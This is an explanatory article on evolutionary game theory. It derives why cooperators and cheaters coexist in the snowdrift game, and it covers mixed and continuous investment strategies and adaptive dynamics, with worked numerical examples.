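# Coexistence of Cooperators and Cheaters in the Snowdrift Game When Strategies Evolve Gradually

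## Why does the snowdrift game keep both cooperators and cheaters when the prisoner's dilemma does not?

The snowdrift game is a mathematical model of cooperation in which a player who helps also benefits from the help. Two players each choose whether to contribute to something both will enjoy, and one contribution is enough to produce it. Biologists and economists also use the more famous prisoner's dilemma, in which help benefits only the other player. Both games are part of evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread or die out when the success of each depends on how common the others are. In a large population, players who help die out in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the snowdrift game they persist alongside players who never help.

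The classical result allows only two strategies. A cooperator makes the full contribution, and a cheater (called a "defector" in many papers) makes none. Later researchers let contributions change in small steps and found that the two types do not always continue to coexist. They kept the payoffs of the two-strategy game and much of its mathematics.

### The blocked road

A snowdrift blocks a road, with a driver in a car on each side. Each driver can get out and shovel or stay in the warm car. If both shovel, they share the work and both get home. If only one shovels, both still get home, but that driver does all the work. If neither shovels, both are stuck until the snow melts in spring, as Hauert describes it in *Mathematical Models of Cooperation*.

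Let b be the benefit of getting home and c the cost of clearing the whole drift, with b larger than c. Game theorists label the four possible payoffs with letters: T for cheating a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, S for cooperating with a cheater, and P for mutual cheating. In the snowdrift game a player then receives:

| Snowdrift game | The other cooperates | The other cheats |
|---|---|---|
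| Player cooperates | R = b − c/2 | S = b − c |
| Player cheats | T = b | P = 0 |

*Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* (Iyer and Killingback, 2016) illustrates the prisoner's dilemma with two people who each produce a blood factor that the other lacks. Donating blood lowers the donor's payoff by c and raises the recipient's by b, and the donor gets no benefit from their own donation.

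| Prisoner's dilemma | The other cooperates | The other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = b − c | S = −c |
| Player cheats | T = b | P = 0 |

The bottom rows are identical because a cheater gets b from a cooperator and nothing from another cheater in either game. Both entries in the cooperator's row are higher in the snowdrift game. A lone shoveller gets home too, which raises S from −c to b − c, and two shovellers split the labour, which raises R from b − c to b − c/2. One shoveller is enough to get both people home, so a second only takes over half of the first one's work.

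Ranked from best to worst, the payoffs are T > R > P > S in the prisoner's dilemma and T > R > S > P in the snowdrift game. Doebeli and Hauert (2005) explain in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* that swapping P and S changes the best reply to a cheater. In both games, the best reply to a cooperator is to cheat, because T exceeds R. The best reply to a cheater is also to cheat in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the snowdrift game it is to cooperate, because shovelling alone and getting home is better than staying stuck.

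In the snowdrift game, one calculating player can exploit another in a way that the prisoner's dilemma rules out. The economist Robert Sugden argues in *Free Riders* (2005) that neither player in a one-off prisoner's dilemma can sensibly expect a free ride, because a player who refuses to cooperate gives the other a reason to refuse too. In the snowdrift game, a driver who is plainly going to stay in the car gives the other a reason to dig.

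A single cooperator in a large population of cheaters meets almost only cheaters, so it earns S, while the cheaters mostly meet each other and earn P, which is 0 in both games. In the prisoner's dilemma S is −c, so cooperation dies out, but in the snowdrift game S is b − c, a positive payoff, so cooperation spreads. A single cheater among cooperators earns T while they earn R, and T exceeds R in both games, so cheating spreads in either. Cooperators can invade cheaters only when S exceeds P, as it does in the snowdrift game. Each type then does better than the other when it is rare, so selection cannot eliminate either.

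### How the shares change

The invasion argument shows that both types persist, but not in what proportion. Finding the proportion requires a rule for how the population changes. The usual rule is replicator dynamics, in which a strategy's share grows when its payoff is above the population average and shrinks when it is below. Payoff can mean number of offspring, in which case the rule describes natural selection, or material success that others notice and imitate. For this reason, Beraldo and Sugden (2015), in *The emergence of reciprocally beneficial cooperation*, treat the biological and economic problems as having the same structure and interpret their own model either way.

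Sasaki and Okada (2015), in *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game*, set the calculation out for any two-strategy game. They assume an infinitely large population whose members meet at random, so that a cooperator is no more likely than a cheater to meet another cooperator (players who interact only with neighbours break this assumption). Let n be the share of cooperators. A player then meets a cooperator with probability n and a cheater with probability 1 − n, and the average payoffs of the two types are

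w_C = nR + (1 − n)S for cooperators,

w_D = nT + (1 − n)P for cheaters.

The population average is n·w_C + (1 − n)·w_D. Subtract that from w_C and what remains is (1 − n)(w_C − w_D). The replicator equation for the cooperators' share is therefore

dn/dt = n(1 − n)(w_C − w_D) = n(1 − n)[(1 − n)(S − P) − n(T − R)].

The factor n(1 − n) is positive whenever both types are present, so the sign of the square bracket determines the direction of change. The bracket compares S − P, the gain from cooperating when the opponent cheats, with T − R, the gain from cheating when the opponent cooperates. S − P has more weight when cheaters are common, and T − R has more weight when cooperators are common.

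With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the bracket reduces to −c. Cooperators earn c less than cheaters at every value of n, because they pay c in every encounter and the benefit they receive depends only on whom they meet. Their share therefore falls to zero. With the snowdrift payoffs, the bracket becomes (b − c) − n(b − c/2), which is positive when n is small, negative when n is close to 1, and zero at a value in between.

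To find that point, set the bracket to zero. Then (1 − n)(S − P) = n(T − R), and collecting the terms in n gives

n̂ = (S − P) / ((S − P) + (T − R)).

At this share, cooperators and cheaters have the same average payoff, so neither type increases relative to the other. From here on, "mixture" means a population like this one, in which two types coexist because they do equally well. In terms of benefit and cost, n̂ = (b − c)/(b − c/2), which Doebeli and Hauert write as 1 − c/(2b − c).

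Suppose getting home is worth b = 1 and digging alone takes effort c = 0.8. Then T = 1, R = 0.6, S = 0.2 and P = 0. Against a cheater, cooperating earns 0.2 more than cheating. Against a cooperator, cheating earns 0.4 more than cooperating. The equilibrium fraction of cooperators is therefore n̂ = 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4) = 1/3. In this mixture, a cooperator earns 0.6 in the third of its encounters that are with other cooperators and 0.2 in the rest, which averages to 1/3. A cheater earns 1 against cooperators and 0 against other cheaters, which also averages to 1/3.

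If an influx of cooperators raises n to one half, cheaters find somebody to exploit more often. They now average 0.5 against the cooperators' 0.4, so the cooperators' share falls. If n instead falls to 0.2, cooperators average 0.28 and cheaters only 0.2, so the cooperators' share rises. The bracket in this case is 0.2 − 0.6n, which is positive below n = 1/3 and negative above it, so n always moves back towards n̂. Populations made up entirely of one type also stay as they are, but only because there is nobody of the other type to multiply or to copy. A few stray cheaters or cooperators are enough to set the shares moving. One of the simulations on EvoLudo, a set of interactive tutorials by Hauert, starts with very few cheaters and settles at roughly 40% cooperators and 60% cheaters.

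### The four outcomes

The derivation of the replicator equation applies to any game with two players and two strategies, and Sasaki and Okada sort the possible dynamics by the signs of S − P and R − T. The names in the last column come from *Dilemmas of Partial Cooperation* (Stark, 2010), which maps these games by the ranking of their payoffs.

| Sign of S − P | Sign of R − T | Rare cooperators spread? | Rare cheaters spread? | Where the population ends up | Best-known game |
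|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | No | Yes | All cheaters | Prisoner's dilemma |
| + | − | Yes | Yes | A mixture, with share n̂ of cooperators | Snowdrift |
| − | + | No | No | All cooperators or all cheaters, depending on the start | Stag hunt |
| + | + | Yes | No | All cooperators | Harmony |

The formula for n̂ also gives a share between 0 and 1 in the stag hunt row, but there the share is a tipping point. Iyer and Killingback's example has two rowers in a double scull who arrive in time for a party only if both of them row. With b = 1 and c = 0.8, their payoffs are R = 1.2, T = 0.5, P = 0 and S = −0.3, and the formula gives 0.3. The bracket slopes upwards here, so a population with more than 30% rowers moves to everyone rowing, and one with fewer moves to everyone drifting. Equal payoffs at some share are therefore not enough to establish coexistence, because each type must also do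 better than the other when it is rare.

The signs do not determine the whole ranking either. The snowdrift order T > R > S > P also requires R > S, meaning that a cooperator does better against another cooperator than against a cheater. Two strategies can coexist without that condition, but the game would then be an odd model of cooperation.

### Why coexistence is still a dilemma

The population does better in the snowdrift game than in the prisoner's dilemma, but still worse than it would if everyone cooperated. In the worked case, everyone in the mixture averages a payoff of 1/3, a little over half of the 0.6 they would average under full cooperation.

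The loss comes entirely from pairs in which nobody shovels. A pair's total payoff is 2b − c whether one member shovels or both do, so a member who shirks only leaves the other to do all the work. With random meeting, nobody shovels in (1 − n̂)² of all pairs. At n̂ = 1/3 that is four ninths of them, which reduces the average payoff by four ninths, from 0.6 to 1/3.

Selection does not correct this, because the benefit of an additional cooperator goes to other players. At n̂, a cheater who switches to cooperating earns the same as before, but a cheating opponent now gets 1 instead of 0, and a cooperating opponent gets 0.6 instead of 0.2. Averaged over the mixture, the switch raises the opponent's payoff by 0.8. Doebeli and Hauert call the game a social dilemma because the population does worse at its evolutionary equilibrium than it would if all its members cooperated.

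How serious the dilemma is depends on the cost. The following table keeps b at 1 and varies c.

| Cost c | R | S | Share of cooperators at equilibrium | Average payoff at equilibrium | Average payoff if all cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
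| 1.2 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

The share of cooperators equals the average payoff because a cheater earns nb, and b is 1. When c is small, nearly everyone shovels and the shirkers barely lower the average payoff. As c approaches b, cooperators become scarce and the population loses most of the possible gain.

The last row is a prisoner's dilemma. Once c exceeds b, clearing the road alone takes more effort than getting home is worth, so S = b − c drops below P = 0, the ranking becomes T > R > P > S, and cooperators disappear. The game remains a prisoner's dilemma while c is below 2b, because both drivers would still be better off if both dug than if neither did. Above 2b, even shared digging is not worth the effort, so there is no longer a dilemma. The depth of the snow therefore determines which game the two drivers play. As c rises to b, n̂ shrinks smoothly to zero, so there is no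 point at which a sizeable group of cooperators suddenly vanishes.

### From hawks to snow

The mathematics of the snowdrift game is older than the story about the snowdrift. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) wanted to explain why animals of the same species so often fight with restraint. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks crash antlers but hold back when an opponent turns away and exposes its flank. Maynard Smith and Price looked for an advantage to the individual, whereas the accepted explanation was that restraint is good for the species.

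They programmed five fighting strategies and simulated 2,000 contests for each possible pairing, with 60 points for winning, −100 for a serious injury and smaller amounts for scratches and for time saved. One strategy, "Hawk", always fights dangerously. Another, "Mouse", never does, and retreats as soon as its opponent fights dangerously. Two Mice averaged 29.0 points each. When a Hawk met a Mouse, the Hawk averaged 80.0 and the Mouse 19.5, while two Hawks averaged −19.5 each. If Mouse is the cooperator and Hawk the cheater, the payoffs follow the order T > R > S > P. The formula for n̂ then predicts that a population of only these two types would settle at about 43% Mice.

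The paper contains no "Dove". In a 1997 interview, Web of Stories' *Developing the Evolutionary Stable Strategy theory*, Maynard Smith recalled that he invented the game now called hawk-dove while in Chicago during the Vietnam War, when talk of hawks and doves was common. That game keeps just two strategies, one that escalates and one that gives way. Political scientists and economists call the same structure the game of chicken.

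Biologists had long used the game to think about fights, but the snowdrift version came from economics. In a 1986 book on how social norms emerge, Sugden drew on the biologists' work to develop the snowdrift game as a new model. Beraldo and Sugden recount that biologists then took up this model. Even so, Doebeli and Hauert complained in 2005 that researchers had studied the game thoroughly as a model of animal conflict but had paid much less attention to it as a model of cooperation.

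### What "evolutionarily stable" means

The 1973 paper also introduced the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy. Roughly, this is a strategy that no rare alternative can outperform once most of a population uses it. Formally, a strategy I is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative J, either I earns more against I than J does, or the two earn the same against I and I earns more against J than J earns against itself. The second condition is needed because a J that does as well as I while rare can become more common by chance. Once its members start to meet each other, I must do better against J than J does to stop it from spreading.

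Neither pure strategy in the snowdrift game passes. Cheaters do better than cooperators against cooperators, and cooperators do better than cheaters against cheaters. What does pass is a player who cooperates with probability n̂ and cheats otherwise. Against such a player cooperating and cheating pay equally well, so every alternative ties on the first part and the second has to decide. Take an alternative that cooperates with some other probability q. Against opponents of this kind, the n̂ player's payoff exceeds theirs by

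((S − P) + (T − R))(n̂ − q)².

This is positive for every q other than n̂, because both advantages are positive in a snowdrift game and a square cannot be negative. In the worked example, it equals 0.6(1/3 − q)².

An individual paired with a random opponent meets cooperation a third of the time, whether everyone in the population cooperates a third of the time or a third of the members always cooperate. Maynard Smith and Price noted the same ambiguity in a second model, a waiting contest between animals that cannot injure each other. A stable population in that model may consist of genetically different individuals or of individuals who vary their behaviour from one contest to the next. The term "evolutionarily stable" therefore applies to mixtures as well as to single strategies. A mixture is evolutionarily stable if no rare variant can invade it.

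The definition covers only the variants in the model, so a population that meets it can still be invaded by a strategy the modeller left out. In the 1973 table, for example, Mice and Hawks both average 23.6 points when the population is 43% Mice and 57% Hawks, and any shift in their shares corrects itself. But the same table includes a third strategy, "Bully", which attacks first but backs down from an opponent that fights back. Bully averages 80.0 against Mice and 4.9 against Hawks, which comes to 37.4 in this population, so it invades easily.

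The classical snowdrift result has the same limit. The replicator equation for two types has one variable, n, so it can show only that the mixture recovers when n shifts. Even a player who cooperates with probability q clears either the whole drift or none of it each time. The two-by-two matrix has no payoffs for a player who always clears half the drift, or nine tenths of it. Sasaki and Okada observed in 2015 that earlier studies had implied that a mixture of cooperators and cheaters might not withstand small mutations in how much a player contributes. To their knowledge, nobody had seriously examined the question.

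## How can a strategy lie between full cooperation and cheating?

A strategy can lie between full cooperation and cheating in two ways. A driver can toss a coin at every snowfall, clearing the whole drift on heads and staying in the car on tails, or can get out every time and clear half the drift. Either way, the driver does half of the digging over a winter. But the two strategies need different models, because the classical payoff matrix only covers drivers who either cooperate fully or not at all at each snowfall.

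Models of continuous and mixed strategies are easy to confuse because both describe a strategy by a number x between 0 and 1. As *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks* (2024) describes them, the number in a continuous strategy is the action itself, whereas a player with a mixed strategy must still either cooperate or cheat each time.

### Cooperating some of the time

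Mixed strategies are the older idea. John Nash proved that games have an equilibrium if players can randomise, even when there is none in pure strategies (*Zero-determinant strategies in repeated continuously-relaxed games*, 2025). A mixed strategy belongs to one player and differs from a mixture, which is a population of two types.

Let x be the probability that a player cooperates. When this player cooperates it earns the cooperators' average payoff w_C, and otherwise it earns the cheaters' average w_D, so overall it earns

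w(x) = x·w_C + (1 − x)·w_D.

The payoff plotted against x is a straight line from w_D to w_C. If cooperators are doing better than cheaters, the line slopes upwards, so a higher x gives a higher payoff. If cheaters are doing better, it slopes downwards. When the population cooperates at the rate n̂, w_C equals w_D and the line is flat. In the worked example (T = 1, R = 0.6, S = 0.2, P = 0), the payoff is then 1/3 for every x.

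D. T. Bishop and C. Cannings proved a general version of this in 1978. If an evolutionarily stable strategy in a matrix game mixes several pure strategies, each of them earns the same payoff as the mixture. Meszéna, Kisdi and colleagues (2001) explain why in *Evolutionary Optimisation Models and Matrix Games in the Unified Perspective*. A pure strategy that earned more than the mixture could invade. If one earned less, a player who stopped using it could invade. Since the pure strategies in the mixture all earn the same, any other mixture of them does too.

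Selection therefore favors no player over another once the population's overall rate of cooperation reaches n̂, even if some players cooperate more than others. For example, with n̂ = 1/3, half the players could cooperate with probability 2/3 while the rest never do. A new variant has an advantage or disadvantage only when it becomes common enough to shift the overall rate. Until then, as Sasaki and Okada note, it can spread by chance.

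### Why the tie is fragile

The tie among all values of x is structurally unstable, meaning that a slight change in the model's assumptions would change the kind of outcome it produces, not just the numbers.

A payoff change of at most a quarter of one per cent of T can determine whether the population ends up with one type or two. Suppose that players who vary their conduct receive a bonus of 0.01·x(1 − x), which is zero for pure cooperators and pure cheaters and never exceeds 0.0025. The payoff line then bends into a shallow hump, and the population settles into a state where everyone cooperates with the same probability, about 0.34. If the bonus is instead a penalty of the same size, the line sags in the middle. Players who vary then cannot invade a population of one third pure cooperators and two thirds pure cheaters, because they earn slightly less than 1/3.

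Dieckmann and Metz (2006), in *Surprising Evolutionary Predictions from Enhanced Ecological Realism*, tried less artificial changes on the hawk-dove game, in which x can stand for the probability of fighting. They first placed the game in a population whose growth slows as it becomes crowded. Crowding affected all strategies alike, so the tie remained. They then let the reward for winning vary randomly between a high and a low value each generation. Any difference between the two values, however small, removed the tie and made a single probability of fighting the stable outcome. This happens because growth multiplies across generations, so a lineage with steady payoffs outgrows one whose payoffs vary around the same average. Pure hawks do well in rich generations and badly in poor ones, pure doves do the reverse, and a player who mixes the two has steadier payoffs.

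Dieckmann and Metz's last change was to let hawkish animals enter contests more or less often than dovish ones. This favoured either a uniform population of players who randomise or a split into distinct types, depending on exactly how the contest rate varied with the strategy.

Meszéna and colleagues show that, despite such disturbances, selection still moves a population close to the equilibrium, because the payoff line has a definite slope away from it. But even a small disturbance can remove the population's resistance to invasion once it gets there. The probabilistic model therefore predicts the amount of cooperation reasonably well, but is a poor guide to whether that cooperation will come from two distinct types or from one.

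### Contributing part of the work

In the second model x is an investment, the amount a player contributes, from 0 for a cheater to 1 for a cooperator. Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback (2004), in *The evolutionary origin of cooperators and defectors*, analysed this version under the name "continuous snowdrift game". A player who invests x and meets a partner who invests y receives

B(x + y) − C(x).

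Each player's benefit B depends on the two players' combined contribution, while the cost C depends only on the player's own contribution. If either player contributes a little more, the benefit rises for both.

The continuous prisoner's dilemma differs in one place. There the payoff is

B(y) − C(x),

so the benefit comes entirely from the partner's investment. If two players face the same partner, their benefits are identical and the one who invests less comes out ahead by the difference in cost. This is true whatever the partner does and however much everyone else invests. Variants that invest slightly less than the rest always spread, and investment falls to zero, as EvoLudo points out in its guide to the game. With investments of only 0 and 1, the payoffs are T = B(1), R = B(1) − C(1), S = −C(1) and P = 0, which is the blood-donation matrix with b = B(1) and c = C(1).

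In the continuous snowdrift game, a player has a reason to invest even when the partner does nothing. Extra digging is worthwhile as long as it raises the benefit B by more than it raises the cost C. How much digging is worthwhile depends on how much the partner digs, because the partner's work already secures part of the benefit. Each player therefore chooses how much to dig, rather than only whether to dig.

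### Giving the curves a shape

To calculate anything, B and C need formulas. The usual choice is quadratic:

B(z) = b2·z² + b1·z,

C(x) = c2·x² + c1·x,

where z is the total investment of the two players. Both curves start at zero, so no contribution means no benefit and no cost. The coefficients b2 and c2 are the curvatures. When a curvature is negative, each further unit adds less than the one before, and when it is positive, each adds more. Sasaki and Okada use quadratics because they are the simplest functions that can produce every basic outcome of gradual evolution in a uniform population (other shapes can behave differently).

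The four payoffs of the classical game come from setting each investment to 0 or 1.

| Payoff | Own investment | Partner's investment | In terms of B and C | In terms of the coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | 1 | B(1) | b2 + b1 |
| R | 1 | 1 | B(2) − C(1) | 4b2 + 2b1 − c2 − c1 |
| S | 1 | 0 | B(1) − C(1) | b2 + b1 − c2 − c1 |
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two differences that drive the replicator equation are then S − P = b2 + b1 − c2 − c1 and R − T = 3b2 + b1 − c2 − c1. Subtract the first from the second and everything cancels except 2b2, so

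b2 = ((R − T) − (S − P))/2.

In a snowdrift game R − T is negative and S − P is positive, so b2 is always negative.

There is a plainer way to see this. The first full contribution to a pair is worth B(1) to each player, and the second adds B(2) − B(1). S exceeds P when the first contribution is worth more than its cost, and T exceeds R when the second is worth less than its cost. The full snowdrift ranking therefore amounts to

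B(1) > C(1) > B(2) − B(1) > 0.

The first contribution adds more benefit than its cost and the second adds less, which requires the benefit to level off. In the worked example, the first contribution adds a benefit of 1, the second adds 0.4, and each has a cost of 0.8. The net gains are therefore 0.2 and −0.4, and the formula gives b2 = (−0.4 − 0.2)/2 = −0.3, so b1 = 1.3.

In the original game, two drivers who both dig share one job, so each has a cost of 0.4 and a benefit of 1. In the continuous game, C depends only on a player's own effort, so each has the full cost of 0.8, but the benefit rises to B(2) = 1.4, as if two full efforts cleared a wider road. R is 0.6 in both games, and the replicator equation for cooperators and cheaters is the same.

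The quadratic form does not suit every version of the original story, though. Sasaki and Okada require the benefit to keep rising up to a total investment of 2. If b is the value of getting home and c is the cost of clearing the road, the road-clearing payoffs meet this requirement only when c is more than two thirds of b. With b = 1 and c = 0.5, the fitted benefit curve peaks at a total investment of about 1.83, so digging beyond that point would reduce the benefit.

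### One matrix, many games

With P set to zero, the matrix supplies three numbers, T, R and S, but the two curves have four coefficients. T and b2 together give b1. The cost coefficients appear in the matrix only as a sum, since

T − S = C(1) = c1 + c2.

The matrix therefore fixes the cost of doing the whole job but not the cost of doing part of it. In the worked example, c1 + c2 must be 0.8. For cost to keep rising as effort increases from 0 to 1, c2 can be anywhere between −0.8 and 0.8. Three cases show the range.

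| c2 | c1 | Cost of half the work | Cost of all the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| −0.4 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The first row would fit a driver who tires, so that the second half of the drift is harder to clear than the first. In the last row, much of the effort goes into finding boots and a shovel at the start, and continuing to shovel takes relatively little. A researcher who observed only full cooperators and full cheaters could not tell these cases apart.

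In the classical mixture, where everyone averages 1/3, a driver who always does half the work averages about 0.51 in the first case, 0.41 in the second and 0.31 in the third, so whether this strategy can invade depends on c2. The coin-tosser earns 1/3 in all three cases.

Writing out the continuous payoff shows how the two models are related. The terms that involve the player's own investment are

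(b1 − c1)·x + 2b2·xy + (b2 − c2)·x².

In the probabilistic game, the terms that involve a player's own x are (S − P)·x + 2b2·xy, with no square. They match those of the continuous game when c2 equals b2, because b1 − c1 then equals S − P. For selection between players, the probabilistic game is therefore a continuous game with one particular cost curve. In the worked example, that curve has c2 = −0.3, one value in the range from −0.8 to 0.8. The payoff bends upwards in x on one side of this value and downwards on the other, which is why such small disturbances could break the tie.

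Jun Tanimoto compared discrete and continuous strategies in 2007 for a multi-player game with linear payoffs, and Zhong, Kokubo and Tanimoto examined the difference between the equilibria of the two in 2012. Sasaki and Okada cite both as comparisons confined to matrix games. When payoffs are linear, the degree of cooperation and the probability of cooperating have the same effect on average payoffs. In the continuous donation game of *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics*, for example, a player who cooperates to degree λ loses λc and gives the other player λb, which is what a player who makes the full donation with probability λ loses and gives on average.

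The type of strategy can still matter when players interact only with their neighbours on a network. Kokubo, Tanimoto and Hagishima (2011), in *A study on how Continuous and Mixed strategies differently enhance network reciprocity*, found that discrete, continuous and mixed strategies led to considerably different equilibria in prisoner's dilemmas on networks. Kishimoto, Kokubo and Tanimoto (2013), in *Combination of continuous and binary strategies enhances network reciprocity*, summarise their group's earlier results. Continuous strategies supported cooperation more robustly than discrete ones on the border between the prisoner's dilemma and chicken (another name for the snowdrift game), and mixed strategies did so on the border between the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Tanimoto (2017), in *Coevolution of discrete, mixed, and continuous strategy systems*, suggests that randomising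 can help a fairly cooperative player avoid some exploitation, because the player will sometimes cheat against cheating neighbours. These studies do not test how a curved cost affects a population that meets at random.

### A dispute over names

Since one matrix fits many continuous games, it is not obvious when a continuous game should be named after a discrete one. Shutters (2013), in *Towards a rigorous framework for studying 2-player continuous games*, argued that researchers who extended two-choice games into continuous ones had caused confusion and sometimes misclassified the game they were studying. Shutters proposed classifying a continuous game by the matrix for its two extremes, full cooperation and full cheating. By this test, one of the scenarios in the 2004 paper on the continuous snowdrift game was really a prisoner's dilemma, and Shutters concluded that cooperation in it must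 evolve to zero.

Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback (2013), in *A comment on "Towards a rigorous framework for studying 2-player continuous games"*, replied with a counterexample in which b2 = 1, b1 = 2, c2 = 5 and c1 = 1. The payoffs for investing fully or not at all are T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −3, which is a prisoner's dilemma. But when everyone invests x, a small increase by one player adds benefit at the rate 4x + 2 and cost at the rate 10x + 1. The added benefit is larger whenever x is below 1/6, so investment rises from zero and settles at 1/6. A lone cooperator who invests fully bears a cost of 6 and ends up with −3, whereas investing 1/6 has a cost of only about 0.31.

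The same matrix can also give the result Shutters expected. If b2 and b1 stay the same and c1 = c2 = 3, all four payoffs are unchanged. But the cost of a small increase in investment is now 6x + 3, which exceeds the benefit of 4x + 2 at every x, so investment falls to zero.

Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback attribute the problem to which players compete with each other. When investments change in small steps, a new variant competes with residents who invest almost the same amount, and full cooperators may never meet full cheaters. The game between players with similar investments can be of any type, and its type can change as the population evolves. They therefore name continuous games by whether players share in the benefits they produce, and they consider the choice of names a matter of semantics.

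Shutters has a point about the label "continuous snowdrift game", since a game of this kind need not have snowdrift payoffs at its extremes, as is also stressed in the reply. But the counterexample shows that the extremes alone do not determine how investment evolves. The reply's claim that any attempt to map continuous games onto discrete ones must fail is too strong, because with quadratic curves the matrix and c2 together determine all four coefficients. Sasaki and Okada use this by requiring both the shared benefit B(x + y) and the ranking T > R > S > P at the extremes. Every game in their family contains the classical mixture of cooperators and cheaters, along with all the intermediate investments that might displace it.

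## Where does a population evolve if everyone starts with the same investment?

A population in which everyone invests the same amount can still evolve, because now and then a player invests slightly more or slightly less. In *The evolutionary origin of cooperators and defectors*, Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback worked out where these small changes lead. Some populations settle at an intermediate investment and stay uniform. In others, everyone's investment falls to 0 or rises to 1, the maximum. Still others evolve to an intermediate investment and then split into players who invest the maximum and players who invest nothing.

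### One small change at a time

The 2004 analysis uses adaptive dynamics, a set of techniques that biologists developed mainly in the 1990s to follow the long-term effects of small mutations. It repeats a short cycle:

1. Everyone invests the same amount, x. These players are the residents.
2. A variant appears that invests a slightly different amount, y.
3. The modeller compares the variant's payoff with the residents' payoff while the variant is still rare.
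4. A variant that earns less dies out. One that earns more spreads and normally replaces the residents, and the cycle starts again with everyone investing y.

Brännström, Johansson and von Festenberg (2013), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Adaptive Dynamics*, name the two assumptions that make this manageable: the resident population has reached equilibrium before each new variant appears, and the variant's growth while rare is enough to predict its fate. As in the two-strategy game, the population is very large and its members meet at random, so a rare variant meets almost only residents and chance does not affect whether it spreads.

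The variant can be a child that differs slightly from its parent, or a player who copies somebody else imperfectly. Geritz and Kisdi (2007) describe the version with reproduction in *Evolution of Cooperation and Cheating*, a course exercise on the same game. Each player's number of offspring rises with its payoff and also depends on how crowded the population is. Crowding multiplies everyone's number of offspring by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the strategies' relative shares, and payoffs alone determine which strategy spreads.

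### Invasion fitness

A variant that invests y among residents who invest x receives B(x + y) − C(y). The residents meet each other and receive B(2x) − C(x). The difference is the variant's invasion fitness:

f(x, y) = B(x + y) − C(y) − [B(2x) − C(x)].

The variant spreads if this is positive and dies out if it is negative. With quadratic curves, the difference in benefit is b2[(x + y)² − (2x)²] + b1(y − x), and the square bracket factors into (y − x)(3x + y). The difference in cost has the factor y − x as well, which gives the form that Sasaki and Okada use:

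f(x, y) = (y − x)[b2(3x + y) + b1 − c2(x + y) − c1].

When y equals x, f is zero, as it should be for a "variant" identical to the residents. Replacing y inside the bracket with x + (y − x) separates the effect of a small step from the effect of its square:

f(x, y) = D(x)(y − x) + (b2 − c2)(y − x)²,

D(x) = (4b2 − 2c2)x + b1 − c1.

D(x) is the selection gradient. For a small step, the squared term is negligible, so players who invest slightly more than the residents spread if D(x) is positive, and players who invest slightly less spread if it is negative.

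One game that Doebeli and Hauert simulated has b2 = −1.4, b1 = 6, c2 = −1.6 and c1 = 4.56, so D(x) = 1.44 − 2.4x. If everyone invests 0.3, the gradient is 0.72. A variant that invests 0.305 has an invasion fitness of about 0.0036. The squared term contributes only 0.000005 of this. A variant that invests 0.295 has an invasion fitness of about −0.0036 and dies out.

A successful invader does not always replace the residents. In the classical snowdrift game, cooperators invade a population of cheaters without eliminating them. But the player investing 0.305 does take over. Once nearly everyone invests 0.305, a remaining player who invests 0.3 has an invasion fitness of about −0.0035, so the old investment disappears. Sasaki and Okada check whether each of any two investments can invade the other, because the payoff difference between them changes linearly with their shares, as it does between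 cooperators and cheaters. Hauert, in *Evolutionary Dynamics*, cites a general proof from 1998 that a sufficiently similar variant takes over if it can invade. The exception is where the gradient is close to zero, because the squared term matters there.

### Getting there and staying there

Repeated replacements move the population in the direction of the gradient. Modellers usually approximate the whole sequence by

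dx/dt = m·D(x),

where m is a positive number. Brännström and colleagues give it as half the product of the mutation rate, the variance of mutation sizes and the population size. The half is there because, on average, only half of all mutations go in the direction that selection favours. The value of m affects how fast the population moves, but not where it ends up.

The movement stops where D(x) = 0, at the singular investment

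x̂ = (b1 − c1)/(2c2 − 4b2).

In the example, x̂ = 1.44/2.4 = 0.6. The gradient is positive below 0.6 and negative above it, so the population approaches 0.6 from either side. A singular investment is convergence stable when the gradient slopes downwards in this way, which requires 4b2 − 2c2 < 0, or

2b2 < c2.

If the gradient slopes upwards instead, a population on either side moves away from x̂.

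A population that reaches x̂ may still not stay there. At x̂, the term with the gradient vanishes, and only the squared term remains:

f(x̂, y) = (b2 − c2)(y − x̂)².

The singular investment is evolutionarily stable if this is negative, which requires

b2 < c2.

If b2 is less than c2, no variant can invade, however much its investment differs from x̂. If b2 is greater than c2, every variant can. In the example, x̂ = 0.6 and b2 − c2 = 0.2, so players who invest 0.595 or 0.605 both do better than the residents, who invest 0.6. The population is at a fitness minimum, because 0.6 is the worst investment a player can make when everyone else invests 0.6.

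### How selection can lead to a minimum

Selection favours the variant with the higher payoff at every step, but the population still evolves to the investment with the lowest payoff. This is possible because each replacement changes the next variant's payoff.

In the example, a graph of a variant's payoff against its investment y is a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at y = 7x − 3.6, where x is the residents' investment. When everyone invests 0.5, the lowest point is at −0.1, outside the possible range, so the whole curve slopes upwards and investing more always raises a variant's payoff. When everyone invests 0.55, the lowest point is at 0.25, still well below the residents' investment. As the residents' investment rises, the lowest point rises seven times as fast and catches up with it at 0.6. Until then, a variant that moved towards the lowest point would have reduced its payoff.

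The conditions for reaching x̂ and for staying there differ by a factor of two because of the partner's investment. When the whole population invests slightly more, both members of a pair do, so the pair's total rises twice as much as when only a variant makes the same increase. The benefit of further investment therefore falls twice as fast when the whole population changes, while the cost of further investment depends on a player's own investment in both cases.

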